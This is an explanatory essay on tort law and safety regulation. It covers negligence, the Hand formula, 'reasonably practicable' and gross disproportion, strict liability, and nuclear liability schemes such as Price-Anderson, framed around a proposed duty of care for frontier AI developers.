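# A duty of care for developers of AI that poses systemic risk

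## What is a duty of care, and when has it been breached?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take precautions against causing certain kinds of harm to others. In September 2026 US senators were debating whether to place one on the developers of frontier AI models, as Rozen reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer is the company that trains and releases it. A deployer is whoever uses the model in a product or an organisation, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on it.

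Judges created the duty of care in cases about coaches, barges and bottled drinks. A legislature that uses the phrase today can give it a new meaning, but courts will tend to fill any gaps in the statute by drawing on those older cases.

### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by breaching a duty of care. The person suing has to prove four things, which the Arizona Supreme Court listed in *Quiroz v. Alcoa Inc* (2018): a duty to conform to a certain standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages.

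Judges settled long ago that drivers owe a duty of care to other road users, including pedestrians, so nobody would dispute this in court. A passer-by who sees a car coming towards a pedestrian and could shout a warning has no such duty. Tort law (the law of civil wrongs) distinguishes between carelessly causing harm and merely failing to prevent it, and *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) uses almost the same example to illustrate the distinction.

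A person breaches a duty of care when their conduct falls below the standard of care, which is the amount of precaution the duty requires in the circumstances. The standard is what a reasonable person would do, so being tired, inexperienced or doing their best does not excuse the driver. A reasonable driver would have watched the road, so the driver's failure to do so was a breach.

To prove causation, the pedestrian must first show that she would have escaped injury but for the breach. If she ran out from behind a van two metres in front of the car, an attentive driver would have hit her too, so her claim fails even though this driver was careless. She must also show that she suffered the kind of harm that made the driving careless. Lawyers have traditionally called this requirement proximate cause. Steenson (2023) explains that the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential but non-binding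 summary of US law by the American Law Institute, drops that term and replaces it with a test of whether the harm was of the same general type that made the conduct wrongful. Suppose the car misses the pedestrian, she takes a quieter street home to calm down, and a roof tile falls on her there. She would have been unhurt but for the driver's glance at the phone, yet the driver is not liable, because falling tiles are not among the risks that make texting at the wheel careless.

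The damage here is the broken leg and the lost wages. If the driver looks up in time and swerves, the pedestrian has no claim in negligence, however bad the driving was. Negligence law doesn't cover near misses, which is one reason legislatures write separate safety duties.

### Who owes a duty to whom

The driver's case is easy because courts have decided so many like it. The hard cases involve people who never met and had no contract. On 26 August 1928 May Donoghue drank a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her. She alleged that it contained the decomposed remains of a snail, which gave her shock and severe gastro-enteritis. She had no contract to sue on because her friend had bought the drink, so she sued the manufacturer in negligence. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held by three to two that she had a case if the facts she alleged were true. Lord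 Atkin reasoned that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbour", meaning anyone so closely and directly affected by an act that the person acting ought to have them in mind. A manufacturer who sells goods in a sealed form, with no reasonable chance for anyone to inspect them before they reach the consumer, therefore owes that consumer a duty of care. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, could not see where such a principle would end.

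His worry came up again in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), a case about financial loss. Caparo bought shares in a company called Fidelity and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that, it said, showed a profit when there was really a loss. In the law report, counsel for the auditors quoted the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning against "liability in an indeterminate amount, for an indeterminate time, to an indeterminate class". Anyone can read a public company's accounts and buy its shares, and the resulting claims could far exceed the auditor's fee and any insurance. Caparo's counsel answered that the class of victims had only to be definable, not small, and that a competent auditor would foresee a takeover bid for a company as weak as Fidelity. The House of Lords sided with the auditors. According to e-lawresources' case note *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*,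 the two sides lacked sufficient "proximity" because the auditors did not know that Caparo existed or what it would use the accounts for.

Lord Bridge said in *Caparo* that a duty needs foreseeable damage, a relationship of proximity, and a situation in which it is "fair, just and reasonable" to impose one. For years lawyers treated this as a test to apply in every case, until the UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Police officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer in Huddersfield had fallen, with him, on top of a 76-year-old woman who was walking past. The Court of Appeal applied the test and found no duty. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that people whose own acts create a foreseeable risk of physical injury owe a duty under long-settled principles, and that judges normally consider what is fair,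 just and reasonable only in novel cases. In those cases they proceed by analogy with earlier decisions. Goudkamp and Nolan's *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2023) describes this as the court giving up the long search for a general formula. Lord Mance agreed with the result but thought it unrealistic to suppose that policy plays no part when judges develop an established category.

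The same judgment restates the rule that protects the silent passer-by, which is that English common law does not normally impose liability for omissions, in particular for failing to stop a third party from doing harm. Exceptions include cases where the defendant has taken on responsibility for the victim or has a special level of control over the source of danger. Abraham and Kendrick think that distinguishing omissions from acts does more harm than good in American law, because courts classify as "failure to act" many situations that they could just as easily treat as ordinary careless conduct, which can also involve an omission, such as a driver's failure to brake.

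American law starts from a wider rule than English law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty of reasonable care towards everyone whose person or property one's activities foreseeably put at risk. The Third Restatement makes this a presumption: people ordinarily owe a duty if their conduct creates a risk of physical harm (section 7), but not otherwise (section 37). Much therefore depends on the meaning of "creates a risk", which the Restatement does not define, as Stapleton (2009) pointed out. Not every state has adopted section 7. The Iowa Supreme Court did so in 2009, in a case about a dismantled trampoline that a storm had blown onto a road. The Arizona Supreme Court refused to in *Quiroz*, and held that an employer owed no duty to a worker's son, whose family blamed his fatal cancer on asbestos dust that his father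 had carried home on his work clothes.

Both duty and breach can depend on foreseeability. A harm is foreseeable, roughly, if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated it at the time. The defendant need only have been able to predict the general kind of harm, not the exact chain of events. English judges consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists. Most American states long did the same, according to *Quiroz*, but the Third Restatement moves the question to breach, and Iowa followed. The move changes who decides, because a judge who finds no duty can dismiss the case before trial, while breach usually goes to a jury. Steenson says this was the purpose of the change, which leaves policy to the court and foreseeability to the jury. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and observe that courts sometimes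 label an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay.

Some losses usually fall outside the duty, however foreseeable they are. The main one is pure economic loss, meaning money people lose without injury to their own body or property. The standard English example is *Spartan Steel* (1973), in which contractors cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owners recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not the profit on four further melts that the power cut prevented. The main exception is for advice to a known person who the adviser knows will rely on it. Claims for emotional or reputational harm also face narrower rules, and damage to society at large, such as interference in an election, hardly fits negligence law.

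### How courts judge breach

Once there is a duty, the court has to decide how much care was enough. It considers whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, how likely and how serious the harm was, and how difficult or expensive it would have been to prevent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. Batsmen had hit balls that far perhaps six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords found no breach because the risk, though foreseeable, was very small. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, decided the same year, the council lost because it had not given goggles to a garage hand with only one good eye. Employers did not usually supply goggles for that work, but an eye injury would be more serious for him than for other workers, since losing his good eye would leave him blind.

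The best-known attempt to state the balance exactly is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges moored outside her. Two men from a tug that needed to move another barge nearby adjusted her lines badly. All six barges broke loose and drifted downriver until the *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving her unattended.

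Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out the precaution is a breach if

B < P × L

Suppose an unattended barge has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking loose over a winter, and would then do $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $5,000. Failing to hire an attendant who would certainly prevent the accident is a breach if the attendant costs $3,000, but not if the attendant costs $8,000.

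Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that in the short days of January, with wartime traffic constantly shifting barges, it was fair to require a bargee on board during working hours. He left open whether anyone had to stay at night, remarking that the barge must not be the bargee's "prison". The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Precautions rarely eliminate a risk, and several can be combined. Economists of law therefore prefer a marginal version of the test, which compares the cost of one more precaution with the expected harm that this precaution alone would prevent. In symbols, if care at level x costs B(x) and leaves a probability P(x) of the loss L, the required level of care minimizes B(x) + P(x)L. At that level, one more unit of care costs exactly as much as the expected harm it prevents, so B′(x) = −P′(x)L. Suppose the loss would be $200,000 and has a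 10% chance of occurring if the owner does nothing.

| Added precaution | Cost | Chance of accident afterwards | Expected harm removed | Breach to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger lines | $2,000 | 4% | $12,000 | Yes |
| Daytime attendant | $5,000 | 1% | $6,000 | Yes |
| Night attendant | $5,000 | 0.5% | $1,000 | No |

The three precautions together cost $12,000 and reduce expected harm by $19,000, so a court that looked only at the package would require all three. But the night attendant alone costs five times as much as the expected harm it prevents.

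To apply the formula, someone has to know P. Hand acknowledged this problem in *Moisan v. Loftus*, two years after the barge case, where he wrote that one might in theory estimate the probability from statistics, but that the statistics were never available. With barges and cars, people can at least guess from experience. For an accident that has never happened, reasonable guesses may be so far apart that the formula gives no answer. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and informed people put its yearly probability anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred. The expected harm is then between $1 million and $10 billion a year. A precaution that would prevent the catastrophe for $100 million a year could cost a hundred times as much as the expected harm, or a hundredth as much. The formula would still support a precaution that prevented it for $100,000 a year, because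 that is less than the expected harm at every probability in the range. But people mostly disagree about the expensive precautions, and the formula doesn't help to settle those disputes.

A tempting way out is to look at what everyone else in the trade does. Hand had dealt with that in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, and other tugs had run for shelter. These two had no working receivers, and tug owners did not generally supply them. Hand's court held against the tugs all the same, since a reliable set cost little. A whole trade, he wrote, may be slow to take up new devices, and in the end the courts must say what is required. (Technically the question was whether the tugs were seaworthy, but lawyers have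 read the case as an authority on negligence ever since.)

Custom had failed as a defence long before the tugs' case. Hand's opinion in *Carroll Towing* cites an 1843 ruling against the owners of a schooner that broke loose in Provincetown harbour with nobody aboard, although leaving vessels empty was the custom there. Custom still matters, and Hand allowed that it might decide whether a bargee had to sleep on the barge. Courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, but a defendant who followed them may still lose, as the tugs' owner did.

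### Judges, statutes and strict liability

In negligence, judges set the standard, and victims can enforce it only after they have been hurt. Legislatures can instead write a duty into a statute and have a regulator enforce it, which is what the senators had in mind. Under such a statute, a police officer can stop the driver with the phone and a court can fine them, even though the pedestrian crossed safely. The statute's wording determines how much care is required and whether victims can sue under it or only the regulator can act.

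Regulators may fall behind a fast-moving industry or come under its influence. A negligence claim can take years or decades to reach judgment, and most viable claims settle before they produce any new law. Regulation can also affect how courts decide negligence claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute aimed to protect people against the kind of harm that occurred. Complying with the statute does not normally clear the defendant, unless the legislature has said that it does.

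Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careful. Courts apply it to a short list of activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. The claimant must still prove causation and damage but need not prove breach, so the owner of a tiger that escapes and injures someone is liable even if the cage was the best available.

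## What makes a duty of care heightened?

A heightened duty of care is any legal rule that demands more than ordinary reasonable care, or that makes a lack of care easier to establish. Judges and legislatures can write such a rule in several ways, which can lead to opposite outcomes on the same facts.

Suppose a company's operations have a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to other people. A precaution that costs $40 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The company would be spending $40 million a year to reduce expected annual harm by $10 million, from $20 million to $10 million.

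| Rule | Must the company take the precaution? |
|---|---|
| Take it if it costs less than the expected harm it removes (the Hand formula) | No, because $40 million is more than $10 million |
| Take it unless it costs over 3 times the expected harm it removes | No, because the limit is $30 million |
| Take it unless it costs over 10 times the expected harm it removes | Yes, because the limit is $100 million |
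| Keep the yearly chance of the harm at 1% or less | Yes, whatever it costs |
| Pay for the harm if it happens, careful or not (strict liability) | No, but the company bears the $1 billion loss |

### Greater danger and greater skill

Judges often say that people who handle explosives or electricity must take "great care". They usually mean that reasonable care takes more effort when the danger is greater, not that a separate standard applies. The Hand formula works the same way. If the company's accident could cause $5 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, the precaution would remove $50 million of expected harm a year, and leaving it out would be a breach.

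*Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998), decided by New York's highest court, supports this reading with an earlier case about an electricity company that had put high-voltage lines in a residential neighbourhood. The ordinary standard was enough to make the company liable for taking too few precautions, because a reasonable person would have seen how extreme the danger was. The opinion also quotes a 1919 Indiana decision that described due care as "commensurate to the danger".

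Special skill raises the standard too. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when his doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury to compare the doctors with ordinary skilled members of their profession, not with ordinary people. But he added that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Doctors disagreed about relaxants at the time, and the jury found for the hospital.

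Under *Bolam*, experts must therefore meet a higher standard than laypeople, but their own profession largely sets that standard. Judge Hand did not let industry practice protect the tug owners without radios in this way. The House of Lords moved closer to his approach in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), which allows a judge to reject professional opinion that has no logical basis.

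In American law, section 12 of the Third Restatement treats above-average skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances that determine what a reasonably careful person would have done. In the example, such knowledge could change the answer by changing the probabilities. If the company's engineers knew that the true chance of the accident was 6% a year, and that the precaution would still reduce it to 1%, the precaution would remove $50 million of expected harm. The company could not then defend itself by citing the 2% chance that an outsider would have guessed.

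### The highest degree of care

Some courts have gone further and set a higher standard for a whole class of defendants. The usual example is the common carrier, a business that transports any member of the public who pays. In the nineteenth century, nearly every American state held carriers to a higher standard in protecting their passengers. New York required "the utmost care, so far as human skill and foresight can go". At the time, steam railways were new, their safety equipment was primitive, and passengers could do nothing to protect themselves.

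New York abandoned the rule in *Bethel*. In 1989 a man boarded a bus in Manhattan and sat on a seat that folded away to make room for a wheelchair. The seat collapsed and severely injured his back. He could not show that the Transit Authority knew of the defect, so he argued that a proper inspection would have revealed it, relying on a record of repairs to a "Lift Wheelchair" eleven days before the accident. The trial judge told the jury that the Authority owed passengers the highest degree of care, and the jury found for the passenger on the inspection point. The New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial.

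The judges thought the original reasons for the rule no longer supported it. Public transport had become at least as safe as private travel, and a jury applying the ordinary standard could already consider both the danger and the passenger's dependence on the carrier. The rule's scope was also odd. In New York it covered the track, the machinery and the vehicles, but not the conduct of drivers or the condition of station platforms, so a passenger hurt by a faulty seat had a stronger claim than one hurt by careless driving. The judges also had a more basic, logical objection, which the same court had raised about half a century before. They reasoned that if reasonable care already means all the care the circumstances call for, nobody can sensibly owe more.

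Other states have kept the higher standard. California's Civil Code still requires "utmost care and diligence" from carriers, and in 2005 the state's Supreme Court held that the duty could extend to a ride at Disneyland. Courts don't take this wording literally. If they did, a carrier would have to take the $40 million precaution in the example, and even one that cost $400 million. Courts say that a carrier does not guarantee its passengers' safety, but they give the jury no figure or ratio to show where the duty stops.

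### So far as is reasonably practicable

British safety law has a test that comes closer to giving a ratio. Part of an underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards, and his widow sued the mine's owner, the National Coal Board. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's training slides, *Reasonably Practicable*. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so had not been "reasonably practicable".

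Lord Justice Asquith explained in 1949 that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so the law does not require every precaution that engineers could carry out. The owner may leave out a precaution only if it proves that the sacrifice required, in money, time or trouble, is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board lost because it had not proved this.

Parliament put the same phrase into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Employers must protect their employees (section 2) and anyone else their work may affect (section 3), in each case so far as is reasonably practicable. Breach is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. Once the prosecution has shown that the employer exposed people to a risk, section 40 requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In *R v Davies* (2002) the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that this violates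 the presumption of innocence, reasoning in part that the employer has chosen to run a regulated business and is the one who knows what precautions it considered.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose experts cannot agree whether the precaution removes $1 million or $100 million of expected harm. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove breach and may fail for lack of evidence, whereas section 40 puts the burden on the company, so the same uncertainty counts against it.

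#### How gross is gross?

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most British workplaces, tells its inspectors that the greater the risk, the higher the ratio of cost to benefit may be before it counts as gross. HSE has no formula for the ratio and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it, but its notes on cost-benefit analysis include some rules of thumb. Its nuclear directorate started from figures that HSE had given to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a factor above 10 as "unlikely".

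The precaution in the example costs four times the expected harm it removes. Under these rules of thumb, the company would have to take it if the accident posed a high risk to the public, but perhaps not if it endangered only the company's own workers, for whom the allowed ratio is 3. Even then, the company's case would be weak if its figures were uncertain, because a ratio of 4 exceeds the allowed ratio by only a third. According to the checklist, some estimates may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and HSE is not persuaded by a result that exceeds the allowed ratio by less than that factor unless the company has used the cautious end of the range.

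A multiplier adds little to the required spending when the estimated probability is very small. The checklist works through a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt 300 others. The estimated chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using 2003 values for deaths and injuries, HSE puts the expected harm at £9,283 over the plant's life. Even with a factor of 10, the company would have to spend no more than about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, that limit would be £9.3 million, so the probability estimate matters far more here than the choice between a factor of 3 and a factor of 10.

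HSE therefore does not rely on arithmetic alone. Companies must normally start from established good practice, and may not use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less unless they have an alternative that is clearly at least as effective. Good practice may differ from what the industry usually does. HSE also ignores whether a particular company can afford a precaution, and gives extra weight to accidents that could kill many people at once, because it considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A company also cannot make a precaution look unaffordable by adding up its cost across the whole business. The railway regulator's guidance, ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), gives the example of a company that owns many dangerous items of the same type. The company must compare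 the cost and risk of each item, rather than cite the total cost of replacing them all.

Some risks are too high to justify, however much it would cost to reduce them. HSE calls them intolerable, and its checklist rules out using cost-benefit analysis to defend them. In a 2001 policy document, it suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its chance exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit works like the 1% ceiling in the example. On its own, a ceiling has the opposite weakness to the multiplier, because once the company reached 1% it could refuse a further precaution that cost almost nothing. British regulators avoid this by requiring companies to keep reducing risks below the ceiling until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

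#### Attacks from both sides

The European Commission thought the British test too lenient. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure the safety of workers "in every aspect related to the work" and does not mention practicability. The Commission argued that employers must therefore be liable for any workplace accident, however careful they had been, with a narrow exception for unforeseeable or unavoidable events. The UK replied that the defence in British law was hard to establish, and that criminal penalties deter employers better than damages, which they can insure against.

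In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), case C-127/05, the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's claim. It held that the directive creates a general duty of safety without prescribing any form of liability. The Commission had conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk, and that some risks are too small to need any precaution. It never explained which precautions the directive required that British law let employers omit. The court decided only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, so the ruling is a weaker endorsement of the British test than it may appear.

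More recent critics think the test is too strict. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned knitting workers whose hearing had suffered from factory noise. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. The Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* took the case to mean that the disproportion need not be gross, but noted that all the justices left the burden of proof on the employer. HSE still tells inspectors in its guidance that the disproportion "must always be gross".

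The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent report for the UK government, found lawyers divided on whether Lord Mance's remark is binding. It recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". A decision-maker would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood and scale, the cost of the precaution, official guidance, and whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Under this test, a company facing a ratio of 4 would have a much better chance of avoiding the precaution. The law firm Burges Salmon had lobbied for the change. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025), one of the firm's lawyers, called the recommended test "substantively identical" to the firm's own proposal.

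The UK government has promised less than that. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it commits to defining "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and to finalizing the change before the end of 2026. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), by 39 Essex Chambers, points out that a change to the 1974 Act itself could affect every high-hazard industry. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late by late September.

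### Duties that stay with the company

A company that hires a competent contractor is not usually liable in negligence for the contractor's carelessness. If the company in the example paid a specialist firm to run its precaution, and the specialist carelessly switched it off, the company could argue that it had taken reasonable care by choosing a competent firm. If the company's duty were non-delegable, it could still hire the specialist but would be liable for the specialist's carelessness.

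The California Supreme Court applied such a duty to a driver in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). Her brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly, which she had no reason to suspect. The court held her liable to the people in the car she hit, reasoning that a car with bad brakes is dangerous enough for its owner to remain responsible for maintaining them. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractors' negligence. The school had taken charge of a child who could not protect herself and had delegated part of that responsibility to the contractors.

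English law also recognizes a non-delegable duty for exceptionally dangerous work, though the courts now keep that category very small. Legislation can impose such a duty more directly. Under the 1989 directive, an employer who brings in outside safety experts remains responsible for safety. All these duties differ from strict liability because somebody must still have been careless.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

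In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held Lancashire mill owners liable for flooding a neighbour's mine, even though they had not been careless themselves. They had hired competent engineers to build a reservoir. The engineers found old mine shafts under the site but failed to seal them, and when the reservoir filled, water burst through into the mine. In the court below, Mr Justice Blackburn had said that someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns added that this rule applies only when the use of the land is "non-natural".

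English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an inspector injured by an explosion inside a munitions factory lost her claim because nothing had escaped from the premises. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land.

American courts ask instead whether the activity was abnormally dangerous. The Second Restatement of Torts lists six factors:

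- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would probably be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the place is suitable for it
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting meets both conditions, but driving is too common to meet the second.

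Most disputes over strict liability are about whether care would have been enough to prevent the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), acrylonitrile, a toxic chemical, leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that shipped it. He reasoned that tank cars leak because somebody maintains or inspects them badly, and that negligence law can deal with that. People disagree about whether care would be enough to prevent harm from developing frontier AI.

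India's Supreme Court went further than either country in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1986). Oleum gas had escaped from a factory in Delhi in December 1985, a year after the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people. The court held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous activity owes the community an "absolute and non-delegable" duty and cannot use the *Rylands* defences, such as an act of God or the act of a stranger. The court also said that damages should rise with the size and wealth of the enterprise, so that they deter large companies as well as small ones. In the later Bhopal litigation, the court doubted in one judgment whether this part of *Mehta* was binding, but it affirmed it in 1996.

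Strict liability may not change the company's precautions. Without the precaution, the company in the example expects to pay $20 million a year in damages. With it, the company would spend $40 million on the precaution and still expect to pay $10 million in damages. The company saves money by going without the precaution, even though it bears the whole loss.

Strict liability can change whether the company carries on the activity at all. Suppose the business earns $15 million a year before paying for accidents. Under the Hand formula it has committed no breach, so the victims bear the losses and the business continues. Under strict liability it expects to lose $5 million a year, which gives it a reason to close or move somewhere safer. That is a good result if the profits reflect the business's full value to society, but it may be a bad one if outsiders gain a lot from the business without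 paying for it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence for AI partly because it takes better account of benefits to outsiders.

### Do degrees of care mean anything to a jury?

Unlike a multiplier or a ceiling, "highest care" gives jurors nothing to calculate, and critics have long doubted that jurors can do anything useful with it. In a 1928 article that *Bethel* quotes, the law professor Leon Green traced the carrier rule to a misreading of English cases and to the rhetorical appeal of demanding the utmost care from the new steam railways. Green thought that the rule had no analytical content and that its one practical effect was to invite jurors to search the carrier's conduct for faults.

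But an instruction that makes jurors search harder for faults may lead them to find a breach where they would otherwise have found none, and a legislature that wanted to heighten a duty might want that effect. The New York judges seem to have accepted that the wording could matter. They held that the error was not harmless, so they did not let the passenger's verdict stand. Neither they nor Green offered evidence of how real jurors respond to the two instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

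Nine years later, in *Boyd v Manhattan & Bronx Surface Tr. Operating Auth* (2007), the same court, the New York Court of Appeals, considered a milder wording. A bus passenger had been hurt when a metal strap slid out of position. The trial judge told the jury to apply reasonable care, but also read out a standard sentence saying that a bus company "is charged with knowing" the dangers of faulty maintenance. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial and advised judges to stop using the sentence, because it suggested that carriers owe a special duty. The sentence had apparently misled the trial judge too, as he had told the lawyers that once the passenger proved a defect, the bus company had to prove that it could not have discovered the defect with due care. That was wrong under New York law, although section 40 deliberately places a similar burden on British employers.

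## How do nuclear power and aviation law enforce extra care?

Nuclear and aviation regulators set numerical limits in advance, such as a maximum radiation dose or a maximum failure rate, rather than relying on phrases like "highest degree of care". They can keep a reactor shut or an aircraft on the ground before anyone gets hurt. In many countries, nuclear law also makes the operator pay for an accident even without proof that the operator was careless.

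### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

American companies told Congress in the 1950s that they would abandon nuclear power unless it limited their liability. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the industry pays and guarantees victims a source of money up to the cap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money would come from these sources, in this order:

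1. The operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. All operators of large reactors then share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this adds $15.0 billion. Operators pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident.
3. A surcharge of 5% on those premiums can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, where the industry's liability ends.
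4. Congress decides whether to pay for anything above that. The Act does not say where the money would come from.

No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the whole pool could take more than six years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, can add new reactors to the scheme until 31 December 2065. Reactors below 100 megawatts are not part of the pool and have a separate liability limit of $560 million.

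No accident has yet required the second layer. The most expensive was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families.

After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators must also waive most of their legal defences, including the defence that they took reasonable care. Congress added this rule in 1966 because it wanted strict liability in every state without rewriting state tort law. After less severe accidents, victims still have to prove a breach of duty. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so people living nearby had to prove a breach.

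Critics call the liability cap a subsidy. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has exceeded $90 billion, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims later, or not at all. Both can be right, because the scheme pays quickly for small accidents but leaves the largest ones partly uncovered. Liability also gives operators no further reason to prevent damage above the cap, since the industry would owe no more for a $100 billion accident at one reactor than for a $17 billion one.

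The pool does give operators a reason to watch each other. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. After Three Mile Island, the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). They also feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them, so the pool may be only part of the reason for the inspections.

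### One company to sue

Suppose a reactor leaks because a supplier sold the operator a faulty valve. Under ordinary tort law, the victims might sue the supplier, the operator and the reactor's designer, each of whom would blame the others. Under the main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims can claim only against the operator, a rule lawyers call channelling. The operator is strictly liable, with few exceptions, such as war, and can recover the money from the supplier only if their contract says so or if someone caused the damage on purpose.

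Channelling means victims don't have to find out whose fault the accident was, and insurers can concentrate their cover on one policy per site. It also means suppliers don't face the threat of a lawsuit, though they may be the only people able to prevent some faults. India tried to keep that threat through a 2010 law, which Parliament passed with the Bhopal disaster in mind. The law let operators recover their losses from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor builders stayed away, and in December 2025 Parliament replaced the law with one that dropped this right.

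The US reaches a similar result by allowing suppliers to be held legally liable but having the operator's insurance and the industry pool cover whoever is liable. The US has also joined a later treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, under which other member countries would contribute to compensation after a large accident. For an accident in the US, the NRC estimates their contribution at up to about $57 million, a tiny fraction of the domestic pool.

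### A radiation limit as the duty of care

American courts have let the regulator's dose limits define the duty of care. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, explained why most fully in *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison Company* (1994). James O'Conner, a pipefitter, felt warm one night in 1983 while working at a nuclear plant in Illinois. About ten months later, a doctor found that he had cataracts and attributed them to radiation. The instruments O'Conner was wearing had recorded a dose of 45 millirems. Federal rules allowed workers 12,000 a year, and the court noted that experts put the minimum dose for cataracts at 200,000.

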